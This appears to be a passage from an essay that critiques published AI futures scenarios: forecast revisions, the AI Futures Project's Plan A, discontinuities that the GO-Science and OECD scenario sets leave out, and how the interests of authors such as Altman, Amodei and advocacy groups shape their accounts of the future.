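The milestones differ, so the rows aren't all directly comparable, but they show fairly clearly that the forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opens with a reminder of an earlier promise to update in both directions.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast being plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if these figures were right, AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the story. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every mental task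 by the end of 2027.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they moved too fast. METR's evidence concerns AI that helps with AI research, and Tadepalli points out that it doesn't show whether such AI would soon become superhuman at everything else. Progress in other fields might depend on data that takes a long time to collect. People who already doubted that step therefore have no reason to change their minds because of METR's report. This seems right, but it concerns only the second of two steps, and the first now looks much closer than it did a year ago.

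Since August, the authors have also changed what they forecast. They now estimate when AI will reach each milestone if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, they hadn't been clear about this assumption, and not all of them were making the same one. The new forecasts are therefore close to policy-off. They are also harder to prove wrong, because if AI arrives late, the authors and their critics can argue about whether somebody slowed it down.

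Anyone who adopted 2027 as an official future in April 2025 and never revisited it would have expected AGI sooner than the authors did for about a year and a half. The authors' estimates then moved closer to 2027. That person's plans might turn out well, but only by luck, because they relied on a date remembered from a title and ignored the reasons the authors have had for each change.

### A future to aim for

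In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long story, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* describes a course of action called Plan A and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

If governments did nothing, superintelligence would arrive in the story's world in 2030. Instead, the United States and China agree to slow down, with ways to check that each keeps its word, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the meantime, several companies in several countries continue to build more capable systems, but slowly. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world would go through the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The authors hope the extra years would give researchers time to learn how to control AI, and governments time to deal with job losses and prevent a few companies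 or countries from gaining too much power.

Plan A is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the economy roughly doubles every year under the plan, and that only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Towards the end of that decade scientists learn how to make AI trustworthy, and in 2040 people hand over control to it.

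This is backcasting, though the authors describe it without using the term. The sharpest criticism of it came from a consultant whom the project had paid to comment on drafts, and who published the remaining objections at the authors' request. The main objection is that some things in the scenario go much better than the authors expect, others go roughly as they expect, and the authors don't make clear which are which.

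The handover in 2040, for example, could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or the one they thought would persuade the most people. In the story, it comes only two years after AI safety has become a proper science, and the consultant would want it to take far longer. Perhaps the authors would too, but thought a slower handover politically impossible. Readers can't tell from the story alone, because the authors left out both the futures they consider unrealistic and those they consider undesirable.

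The consultant also argued that deciding how optimistic to be is a political act. If a group known for worrying about AI publishes a plan with centuries' worth of scientific progress in a few years, other people can say that even those who worry about AI want to go fast, and anything slower starts to look unrealistic. The plan could also shape expectations about China. It is optimistic enough to include a treaty between the two governments but assumes that neither will trust the other, which may strengthen the belief that a race is normal. The consultant suggested, among other things, removing every date after the treaty, since the pace from then on ought to depend on what researchers discover and what citizens vote for.

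The authors' general answer is that Plan A is what they think should happen and is also "plausible enough to aim for". They have published supplementary material on particular choices, including the timing of the handover. Kokotajlo told the consultant that he was sympathetic to the criticisms but rejected the claim that the project had uncritically accepted the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He said that his predictions since 2021 had been fairly accurate overall, that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than in *AI 2027*, and that companies' use of AI to speed up their own research was already having an important effect on the real world.

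That is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, but it doesn't answer the charge of selective optimism, which concerns what the authors want and how they chose it. They could answer that charge with little effort by marking each main event in the story as something they want, something they only expect, or something they accept for the sake of an agreement.

### What an open recommendation gains and loses

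Even with this fault, an openly recommended future is easier to argue with than an implicit one, and the organisation that publishes it gets more useful objections. Critics don't have to infer the preferred future from the colour of a chart, so they can go straight to its costs. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader objected that Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all computing, which the reader found at least as frightening as superintelligence. Another disputed Plan A's claim that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning and so wouldn't be worth attempting. This reader wrote that China might sign the treaty and cheat anyway, because the treaty would slow America down whether or not the secret project succeeded.

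Events test an open recommendation much less than they test a forecast. If the United States and China never reach an agreement, that won't show that Plan A was a bad plan, and nobody will be able to grade its account of 2035 as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the account of 2025. An unlikely plan can still be worth pursuing if it would prevent a large enough loss, so the commenter who thought the plan's chances too small to be worth considering went too far. But readers who spend hours imagining a successful treaty may start to think it more likely than it is, as Carroll's volunteers did with Carter's victory, and saying "this is not a prediction" at the start may not prevent that.

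Plan A also depends on some forecasts, which events can test. One is that by 2028 American leaders will see AI mainly as a race with China. One reader pointed out this assumption and thought politicians were more likely to take over the AI companies, which are unpopular. Another forecast is the default date of 2030 for superintelligence. Four months after publishing the plan, its authors thought AI might well match top experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027. If they are right, the two governments will probably have much less time to negotiate than in the story.

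## Sudden breaks that the scenarios leave out

Eli Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, even though it is a long story with room for them. Sets of four or five short scenarios have less room. If a set leaves out sudden events, change is smooth in every scenario, and readers will plan for smooth change whichever one they prefer.

### What counts as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a sudden break in a trend, or a change in kind, that extrapolation would not produce. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), an article about scenarios for society and the environment, defines the term more narrowly, counting only lasting changes in how a system works and not disturbances from which it returns to its earlier course. If shares in AI companies halved and recovered within two years, the fall would meet only the broader definition. If investors also stopped paying for ever larger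 training runs, it would meet both.

Five kinds of break matter most for AI. Most of the past examples below come from *Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005), a doctoral thesis on scenarios and discontinuity.

| Kind | Past example | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The spread of the internet and mobile phones | AI suddenly solves problems that people thought were decades away, or stops improving |
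| Financial | The crisis in Asia's fast-growing economies in the 1990s | Investors stop paying for data centres |
| Political | The collapse of communism in Europe | A government takes over AI companies or forbids them to sell |
| Military | The wars in the former Yugoslavia | Fighting cuts off the supply of chips |
| Deliberate halt | Biologists' pause on some DNA experiments in 1974 | Governments agree to stop training more capable systems |

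A halt is often political too, but it deserves its own row because the people who impose it are targeting AI itself and can later lift it. One kind of break can also cause another. For example, a war over chips could crash the stock market.

Van Notten points out that 25 years before he wrote, few Europeans would have predicted a reunited Germany with Berlin as its capital, or a single currency. He thinks planners have been slow to take such breaks seriously, but he doesn't think breaks have become more common.

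### How many studies include one

Van Notten and two colleagues also compared 22 scenario studies. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on scenarios, summarises the results. Eleven of the studies contained no discontinuity. Ten of the other 11 relied on group discussion and judgement instead of a formal procedure. None of the studies based on computer models contained a discontinuity.

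In 1999, a US commission on national security examined 20 sets of scenarios and, according to the European Environment Agency, found that all of them tended to extrapolate the worries of the day. The commission's own main report, published two years before the attacks of September 2001, warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States.

Twenty-two studies are a small sample, and all are older than today's AI. The comparison also can't show that models cause the omission, because organisations that ask for numbers may also be the ones that dislike surprises. But a model could cause it, because modellers fit their equations to the past and then keep them for the whole of the future, so the modelled system always works the same way. *Global Discontinuity* lists this practice among four reasons for what it calls "continuity bias". The other three are a belief that change is usually gradual,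 scientists' reluctance to speculate, and pressure from governments that have to agree on the result. The four reasons come from its authors' own experience, and the article doesn't measure how much each one matters.

### How ordinary methods remove breaks

The normal steps of making a scenario set, most of them sensible, tend to remove sudden breaks without anyone having to decide to leave them out.

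Extrapolation is the most direct reason that scenarios leave out sudden breaks. For software, Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes, the length of the longest tasks that AI could complete about half the time in 2025. If that length doubles every seven months, it doubles eight times in 56 months and reaches 137 × 2⁸ minutes, or about 24 days, by mid-2030.

The curves for Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates are all smooth. Only Progress Stalls has a break in the trend, so the calculation allows for a sudden stop but not a sudden jump. Even in Progress Accelerates, AI improves only a little faster with each doubling. Hobbs and colleagues used the calculation as one input among several, and they do mention breakthroughs in their descriptions. But they treat a breakthrough as a reason for a faster curve, never as a sudden event that a ministry has to deal with.

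Consistency checks, such as GO-Science's in 2023, remove other breaks. People often think a combination of outcomes makes no sense because they have never seen it. Postma and Liebl argued in 2005, as the European Environment Agency reports, that common scenario methods systematically exclude surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent. In early 2026, many teams would have crossed out a scenario in which the American government wanted its companies to lead the world in AI and also made one of them withdraw its best models, but this happened in June.

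Planners still need a way to keep real contradictions out of their scenarios. Postma and Liebl suggested asking what would have to happen for an unlikely future to come about. If someone can give a reasonable answer, that future isn't impossible.

After the checks, GO-Science's experts voted on combinations of end states, such as high capability with low cooperation, so nobody could vote directly for a crash or a war. Even if those had been on the list, experts who each feared a different event would have split their votes. GO-Science did ask for diverse scenarios, which should have helped unusual candidates, and it is hard to tell which effect was stronger. Experience is of little use for judging something that has never happened, but van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster (2006) describe how professional futurists use it as an anchor when they are in doubt, and suggest that this can turn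 doubts into certainties.

Plausibility tests disfavour sudden breaks for the same reason, since an event usually leaves little evidence before it occurs. The IPCC applied such a test to its 40 emissions scenarios of 2000, which, according to *Global Discontinuity*, explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* recommends a different test, based on the economist G. L. S. Shackle's question of how surprised a person would be if something happened. Under this test, an event is plausible if nobody can name anything that would prevent it, even if there is no evidence that it is coming.

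Finally, a scenario set in a fixed year tends to leave out events that end before it. GO-Science sensibly describes the world in 2030 so that its scenarios won't go out of date with every new model. But a description of 2030 can easily omit a three-week emergency in 2026, and it also excludes anything expected in 2031.

### The breaks that GO-Science and the OECD kept

GO-Science used most of these methods, yet its 2026 set includes several breaks. Slow Burn has a market correction in 2028. In Open Frontier, businesses turn to cheaper models that anyone can download, the value of the leading developers falls, and that sets off a wider correction in the same year. A conflict in East Asia also interrupts the supply of chips in that scenario. In Take-Off, AI that automates its own development leaps ahead of human experts, and a partnership between the US government and the leading companies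 controls who can use the results.

However, the breaks are milder and later than they could be. The correction in Slow Burn doesn't cause a recession, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030, so it hardly counts as a discontinuity in the narrower sense. The breaks that GO-Science dates all come in 2028 or later. The set came out in June 2026, and nothing dramatic happens in any scenario in the 18 months after that.

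The corrections and the conflict also appear only in the two scenarios where AI progress slows, and they help explain the slowdown. In no scenario do investors lose their money while AI keeps improving quickly. This could happen if competition made very capable AI too cheap to be profitable.

None of the scenarios includes a deliberate halt to AI development. GO-Science's policy-off rule explains why Britain doesn't impose one, but the rule covers only the British government. The American and Chinese governments take many actions in these scenarios, and they could have agreed to a halt.

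Some of the largest breaks appear after the scenarios end, in the short, unscored outlook to 2040 that closes each narrative. In the outlook for Slow Burn, slow progress could leave institutions "surprised" by a later breakthrough. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, the United States could nationalise its leading AI companies and restrict access to their systems, and sudden breakthroughs "could be imminent". These are serious possibilities, but a department that tests its plans against the world of 2030 won't have to plan for them.

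GO-Science leaves other shocks to an exercise that departments can run for themselves. It describes three types and gives one example of each:

| Type of shock | GO-Science's example |
|---|---|
| A policy that people expect to work fails | Safety checks agreed by governments and companies fail, because nobody can test a general AI system in every use |
| A trend that people expect to continue stops | Big technology companies fall behind the frontier and don't catch up |
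| Something that nobody expects happens | Everyone supports the industry's safety standards |

Officials then ask whether the shock makes some scenarios more likely, how it changes conditions in their field, and what they could prepare. The third example is useful because it is a pleasant surprise, which planners easily forget to consider. But none of the examples is a crash, a war, a halt or a sudden jump in what AI can do, so a department that wants to test one of these has to come up with it on its own.

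The largest technical break in the OECD's scenarios is superintelligence, which Hobbs and colleagues treat as a variant of Progress Accelerates. They give it two paragraphs and a row of scores, most of them above human level. They introduce it and the variant for artificial general intelligence as "speculative", but not the other six. Yet some of the experts they interviewed thought superintelligence plausible by 2030, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't rule out any scenario or variant. They cover a halt in half a sentence, where their description of Progress Stalls mentions that policy might stall AI "deliberately or unintentionally".

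### The sets against the events of 2026

Two breaks in 2026, one technical and one political, show how well the scenario sets prepared their readers. The table lists what each scenario allowed for.

| Scenario | AI in mathematics | The US government and leading AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: Progress Stalls | Some university-level problems in mid-2030 | Not covered |
| OECD: Progress Slows | Researcher-level reasoning by mid-2030 | Not covered |
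| OECD: Progress Continues | Better than experts at many kinds of reasoning by mid-2030 | Not covered |
| OECD: Progress Accelerates | Better than experts at almost all kinds of reasoning by mid-2030 | Not covered |
| GO-Science: Slow Burn | Not mentioned, but AI is still poor at new insights in 2030 | Governments restrict trade in what AI developers need |
| GO-Science: Open Frontier | The same | Export controls limit computing power |
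| GO-Science: Augmented Growth | Far better than experts by 2030 | Directs the leading companies without owning them |
| GO-Science: Transformation Economy | Far better than experts from 2029 | The same |
| GO-Science: Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029 | Controls access to the best systems |

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.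 The previous record for a single year was four.

Extrapolating from the OECD's figures would not have predicted the Riemann proof. The length of mathematics problems AI could solve, measured by how long a human expert would take, was 119 minutes and doubled every 2.9 months. At that rate, it would have reached about 45 hours after the thirteen months from October 2025 to November 2026. The comparison is rough, because the figures describe competition-style problems that AI solves half the time, while the Riemann proof is a single best result and Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. The measure also doesn't apply to a problem that no human expert had solved in 167 years.

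Hobbs and colleagues did get the direction of progress right. They expected it to be fastest where a computer can check the answer, such as in mathematics, and in one variant of Progress Stalls, theorem-proving programs keep improving while most other AI does not. A reader of Progress Continues would have expected AI to outclass mathematicians, but only in 2030.

GO-Science had later evidence and did somewhat better at the top of its range. In Take-Off, AI compresses "decades of scientific breakthroughs" into years. That now looks like a fair description of mathematics in 2026, about three years earlier than in the scenario. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, at the bottom of the range, AI beats experts at software, cybersecurity and optimisation but still has few new insights in 2030. For mathematics, both scenarios were out of date within six months of publication.

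Mathematics also reached this point without the rest of the Take-Off scenario happening. For example, American AI companies still compete with each other, whereas in the scenario the leading ones have joined a single partnership. A planner who had waited for the whole scenario to happen would have missed the change in mathematics.

**Government control.** On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of one of its models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now licenses AI models in practice.

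GO-Science published its set three days after the withdrawal. Its introduction still described American policy as "growth-first" and unregulated, understandably, since it must have been finished earlier. But in three of its scenarios the US government exerts control over the leading companies, and in Take-Off, Britain gets only limited access to the best systems, several months late. So GO-Science had thought of this kind of event, but placed it around 2030. It had also thought of export controls, but mainly as a way to keep chips from rival countries, whereas in June the US government used them against an American company's own products.

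The OECD's scenarios include no comparable break, because they describe what AI can do and treat politics as one cause of faster or slower progress. The omission reflects their subject more than a mistake, but a ministry that used only these scenarios would have had no reason to ask what it would do if its main AI supplier had to withdraw a model overnight.

The breaks in finance and war are not due until 2028, so it is too early to judge them. The two misses in timing don't refute either set of scenarios. Progress in robotics could still follow one of the OECD's slower scenarios, and neither publisher offered its scenarios as forecasts. It is also easy to pick out surprises after they have happened and fault scenarios for omitting them. A fairer test would include the breaks that people feared for 2026 but that never came. A set full of those would have wasted a lot of officials' time.

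It matters more whether a department that had used the scenarios would have coped. In Transformation Economy, access to the best AI can depend on a country's alliances. A department that took this scenario seriously might well have found a second supplier, but it would probably have planned to do so by 2029. The sets gave readers some idea of what could happen, but too little reason to think it could happen soon.

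### Whether breaks belong in the set at all

GO-Science's separate exercise suggests a good reply to all of this. Five scenarios can't contain every shock. If planners wrote a version of each scenario for every combination of five possible shocks, they would have 5 × 2⁵, or 160, scenarios. If they put one shock into each scenario instead, they couldn't separate its effect from the rest of the story. It is simpler to write calm scenarios first and then interrupt them with shocks.

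*Global Discontinuity* describes how Pedde and other climate researchers added sudden shocks, or "wild cards", to a standard set of long-term pathways. The shocks included a pandemic and the collapse of the internet. Readers could see how each one changed scenarios they already knew.

The reply works well for temporary shocks but less well for lasting changes. In an afternoon, a department could use any of the five scenarios to test its plans for an interruption like the 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models. But if AI can suddenly do in months what a whole field did in decades, or if governments halt its development for ten years, there is no earlier course to return to, and the rest of the scenario no longer makes sense. Such changes need at least one scenario of their own that includes the break from the start.

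Separate tests also help only if somebody runs them. When the health department used the GO-Science scenarios, it chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because it wanted to assume that AI would be very capable. That choice was reasonable for planning hospitals, but it left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which contained both market corrections and the conflict in East Asia. Unless the department added those events back as shocks, it did not test its plans against a crash or a war.

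## What the authors stand to gain

Neither GO-Science nor Hobbs and colleagues sells AI, but neither made a deliberate halt to AI a separate scenario. AI companies have an obvious reason to leave a halt out of their scenarios, because they would lose far more from it than a ministry would. They also have reason to leave out futures in which the public refuses their products or they go bankrupt. Governments and think tanks can also gain from the futures they publish, though usually in influence rather than money.

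It is tempting to conclude that all these accounts are slanted. But an author can have a motive to exaggerate and still be right.

### One future, built by the industry

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay on his personal blog, that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He expected AI that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

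In Altman's future, the people who build AI do nearly everything that matters. He writes that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is "building a brain for the world". Other people mostly adapt to it, although society has to set broad limits on what users may do. He mentions good governance once, in brackets, and mentions no law or regulator.

Altman thinks the good outcome depends on two steps. First, researchers have to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems act towards what people collectively want in the long run. Then companies should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting it become too concentrated in any person, company or country. He wants the world to start discussing the limits soon and to give users a lot of freedom within them. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will be getting rich so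 quickly that it can consider policies it never could before, though he doesn't name any.

OpenAI sells cheap, widely used AI, so the second step suits the company. A world in which no company has too much power might suit it less well, and the essay is more than an advertisement. But Altman never says what should happen if researchers can't solve alignment. In the future he describes, nobody halts the work, voters don't reject it, and OpenAI doesn't run out of money. His opening metaphor, that we are "past the event horizon", even rules out turning back, because nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return.

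Altman's essay fits the simplest version of the charge, that authors present a single future as both likely and desirable, better than any other account considered so far. GO-Science, the OECD paper and *AI 2027* all distinguished what was likely from what was desirable to some degree. Altman mostly writes that things "will" happen, and he plainly hopes they do. But he signed the essay and published it on his own blog, so few readers will mistake it for a neutral survey of possible futures.

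Two commentators who disagree about AI both noticed that Sam Altman's "gentle singularity" essay is trying to persuade its readers. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, by a writer who favours rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and points out that his essay's title makes superintelligence sound manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of trying to convince people that everything will be fine, when Mowshowitz thinks that by default it won't be. Their agreement is decent evidence that the essay is meant to persuade, but not that its predictions are wrong.

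### A hopeful essay and a grim one

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has published one long essay about his hopes for AI and another about his fears. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right" in the five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI arrives. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for weeks, and would run as millions of copies.

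Amodei thinks market forces drive the development of AI, and that AI would then do much of the scientific work itself. In biology, he thinks scientists could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. The limits on how quickly the benefits arrive include slow experiments, missing data, the laws of physics and people. He lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that regulation or "misplaced fears" held back, and he thinks clinical trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy. He therefore treats public refusal as an obstacle to the good future, and in this essay he doesn't consider whether people might be right to refuse some uses of AI.

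He also says he had previously written little about AI's benefits because companies that write about them can sound like propagandists, and because he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' term for promoting the investments they own.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), asks readers to imagine advising a government on what to fear if 50 million geniuses appeared in a single country around 2027. The geniuses might have hostile goals. They might help terrorists, or help a dictator or a company seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could do unforeseen damage.

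Amodei argues that companies and governments both have to act, and he thinks the odds are good if they do so carefully. He wants companies to take voluntary steps and governments to pass limited rules that bind everyone, while researchers find out whether the evidence supports stronger rules. He sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified. He also writes that nothing in the essay is meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". The hopeful essay is therefore closer to a vision and the grim one to a warning, and neither presents a single future as both likely and desirable.

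However, both essays treat AI's course as inevitable. In 2024 Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, and in 2026 he used the same word for the dangerous passage ahead. This is a convenient belief for someone who runs an AI company. If AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, the company only has to justify how it builds AI, not whether it should. The belief could still be true, since many companies and at least two great powers are competing. But "inevitable" is a strong word for something governments can interrupt, as the US government did five months after the second essay, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

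In both essays Amodei also rejects two extremes and settles between them. In 2024 the extremes are that AI transforms the world almost instantly and that it adds very little. In 2026 they are that AI can't turn on people and that it inevitably will. This makes Anthropic's position the middle option, which shoppers in Simonson's experiments tended to choose. Amodei gives reasons for rejecting each extreme, so it would be unfair to call this a trick, but readers should judge those reasons and give the position no credit for being in the middle.

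### What governments and institutes can't easily write

British taxpayers pay for the GO-Science scenarios, and British officials are their main readers. GO-Science produced the 2026 set with the government's science department and its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI. Another eleven departments, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence, contributed to the workshops. Officials therefore helped to write scenarios that will be used to test their own policies. They know which questions their departments face, which makes the set more useful, but they may prefer not to describe futures that would embarrass their ministers.

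The policy-off rule excludes scenarios in which British policy makes things worse, for example by spending heavily on a technology that fails, so GO-Science doesn't have to write any. GO-Science also lists among its key findings that AI could cause serious and even existential harm "without government intervention". A government office has an interest in reaching that conclusion, because it gives officials more to do. GO-Science does consider what would happen if a policy failed, but only in its exercise on shocks.

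Diplomacy may have affected the scenarios' wording more than their plots. Take-Off, the most dangerous of the five scenarios, mentions concerns about "attempts to access proprietary AI technologies through illicit means" and uncertainty about security in "strategically sensitive areas", but GO-Science names neither the thieves nor the areas. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a model. CFG's account of how it designed its own scenarios mentions a Chinese invasion, blockade or quarantine of Taiwan. GO-Science knew Taiwan mattered, since it reports in its notes on the evidence that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. A government that has to deal with China probably can't publish a story about Chinese theft as freely as a charity can. If so, officials who read only the scenario may prepare less well for that danger.

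Yet GO-Science included outcomes that ministers would not like. In Transformation Economy, the profits from AI flow overseas and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States. In Take-Off, Britain loses much of its influence in the world.

The OECD has to satisfy many governments at once. Delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, gave input on the paper by Hobbs and colleagues. Its scenarios contain very little about which countries gain or lose. This may be because no wording would have suited every delegation, but it could equally be because the paper is about what AI will be able to do.

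Think tanks usually depend on donors or commissions, and they need officials to keep listening. CFG describes its choices unusually openly, so we can see how this need might affect a set of scenarios. It started with 25 factors that could shape AI's future, kept nine, and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't. This gives 512 combinations, from which CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

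CFG's scenarios include powerful models that anyone can download only when people misuse them on a large scale. CFG left out the harmless version "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it had to limit the number of scenarios. This is a reasonable way to attract officials' attention, but those who read the set will see such models only alongside disasters, so a law restricting them will look better than it should. Although CFG has no product to sell, its choice would help companies that don't let people download their models.

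### The same experts and the same figures

Hamish Hobbs was the lead drafter of the OECD paper. He was later at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, when GO-Science listed him among the 16 outside experts who reviewed or advised on its 2026 set. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM are also on the list. GO-Science notes that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the experts' views. The report cites the OECD paper as a source.

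The links also run in the other direction. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts. One of them, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the AI Security Institute, which later helped produce the GO-Science scenarios. Another, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's risks. Members of that report's writing team advised the OECD authors, and both GO-Science and CFG used the report as a source.

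Researchers outside government also discuss their scenarios with each other. The research group Convergence Analysis founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group in which people from several organisations met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios. CFG took part, exchanged ideas with the team behind *AI 2027*, and drew on a story Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. When GO-Science's first set of scenarios came out during the project, CFG saw that it used a similar method and took this as further support for its own.

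This sort of criticism ought to catch mistakes, but the groups risk coming to share the mistakes that none of them notices, and readers may then take their agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose five groups estimate when AI will reach some milestone. They are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of the five is then only as reliable as the average of 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent estimates. Adding more groups would barely help, because at that correlation even a thousand estimates are worth no more than two independent ones.

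Nobody has measured the correlation between published AI scenarios, but it is unlikely to be zero. Both GO-Science and the OECD relied on METR's task lengths, and most of their scenarios dated AI's progress in mathematics years too late. But Todd found that nearly all forecasters had underestimated recent progress, so the two publishers might have made this mistake without sharing any advisers.

The two sets of scenarios differ even though they shared experts. Hobbs and colleagues included a scenario in which AI hardly improves by 2030. Four months later GO-Science, with Hobbs among its advisers, published a set without one. AI companies may have influenced this, since GO-Science consulted two people who worked for them, while the OECD interviewed eight academics and Sandbrink. But GO-Science also had newer evidence, which had already ruled out the OECD's lowest scenario for software. GO-Science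 also wrote Open Frontier, in which the leading developers lose much of their value, despite Legg's involvement.

Some overlap among advisers is unavoidable, because few people know both what the leading companies are building and how a ministry works. A publisher that refused to consult anyone who had advised another publisher would have less informed advisers. Shared data may be the more serious problem, because METR is one of very few organisations that publish this kind of measurement. If its tasks turned out to be a poor guide to ordinary work, several sets of scenarios would be wrong for the same reason, however carefully their authors had chosen their experts.

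### The futures of three rival camps

Commercial interest can't explain every one-sided future, because campaigners and academics write them too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps that disagree about AI, using one manifesto-style text from each. *The Problem*, by MIRI, represents people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. A manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who care most about the harm AI already does.

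For each text, they asked what the future society looks like, who wins and loses in it, what role science and technology have, and how much people can still change the outcome.

| Text | The future to avoid | What people should do | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI that nobody controls wipes out humanity | Agree on a global "off switch" | Governments acting together, with expert advice |
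| Andreessen | Stagnation, fear and heavy regulation | Build faster | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing injustice | Refuse harmful systems and share power over research | The communities that AI affects |

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. They think such stories leave governments with too few options, and they trace similar thinking in official policy. They also cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who read the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments that compete with each other therefore use the word "inevitable", as Amodei often does.

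The finding is less striking than it sounds, because anyone who asks for action has to forecast what will happen if nobody acts. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will spread without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. Such a forecast becomes a problem when its author claims that only one remedy could work, and the three texts differ on this. MIRI comes close to making that claim. DAIR insists that communities can choose to reshape AI or reject it, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call its view deterministic mainly because it expects existing institutions to reproduce injustice unless somebody resists. They also say that some critical scholars see governance as futile, yet they describe the same camp as favouring regulation and having influenced Europe's AI Act.

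The evidence is also thin. One text can't represent a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev present their work as a snapshot. They interpreted the texts themselves and don't report checking whether other readers would classify them the same way. Their own paper also ends with a remedy, which they call pragmatic governance. Governments would learn from AI's observed effects and revise their rules.

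Authors can gain influence as well as money, and each remedy would give more influence to people like its author. Andreessen wants to leave the future to entrepreneurs, whose companies he invests in. MIRI's plan would need experts on the dangers of superintelligence, and DAIR's would move power and research funding towards the kind of work DAIR does. If having something to gain discredited an account of the future, we would have to reject all three and consult only people with no stake in AI, who probably know little about it.

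### From motive to bias

The usual argument for bias is that a company would profit if people believed in the future it describes, so its account must be slanted. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) more cautiously suggests that people still discuss artificial general intelligence partly because of "the business motives of economic actors", though he also mentions the influence of science fiction.

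People can stand to gain from a belief without holding it for that reason. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world has a good reason to start an AI company, so we should expect the heads of AI companies to believe this even if they are completely honest. Investors also pay for accurate forecasts when they can recognise them.

A motive makes an author's claims less informative. Suppose that a company would call its plans safe 95% of the time if they were safe, and 90% of the time if they weren't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the plans were safe should move only to 51% after hearing the company's assurance. The assurance still doesn't lower the probability, so people who treat a company's optimism as evidence of danger are mistaken. They should set the assurance aside and look at the arguments and data that come with it.

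Rehak writes that language models imitate the form of the texts they learned from and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". A reader who distrusted the companies' motives and accepted this conclusion in 2025 would have been badly prepared for the mathematical proofs of 2026.

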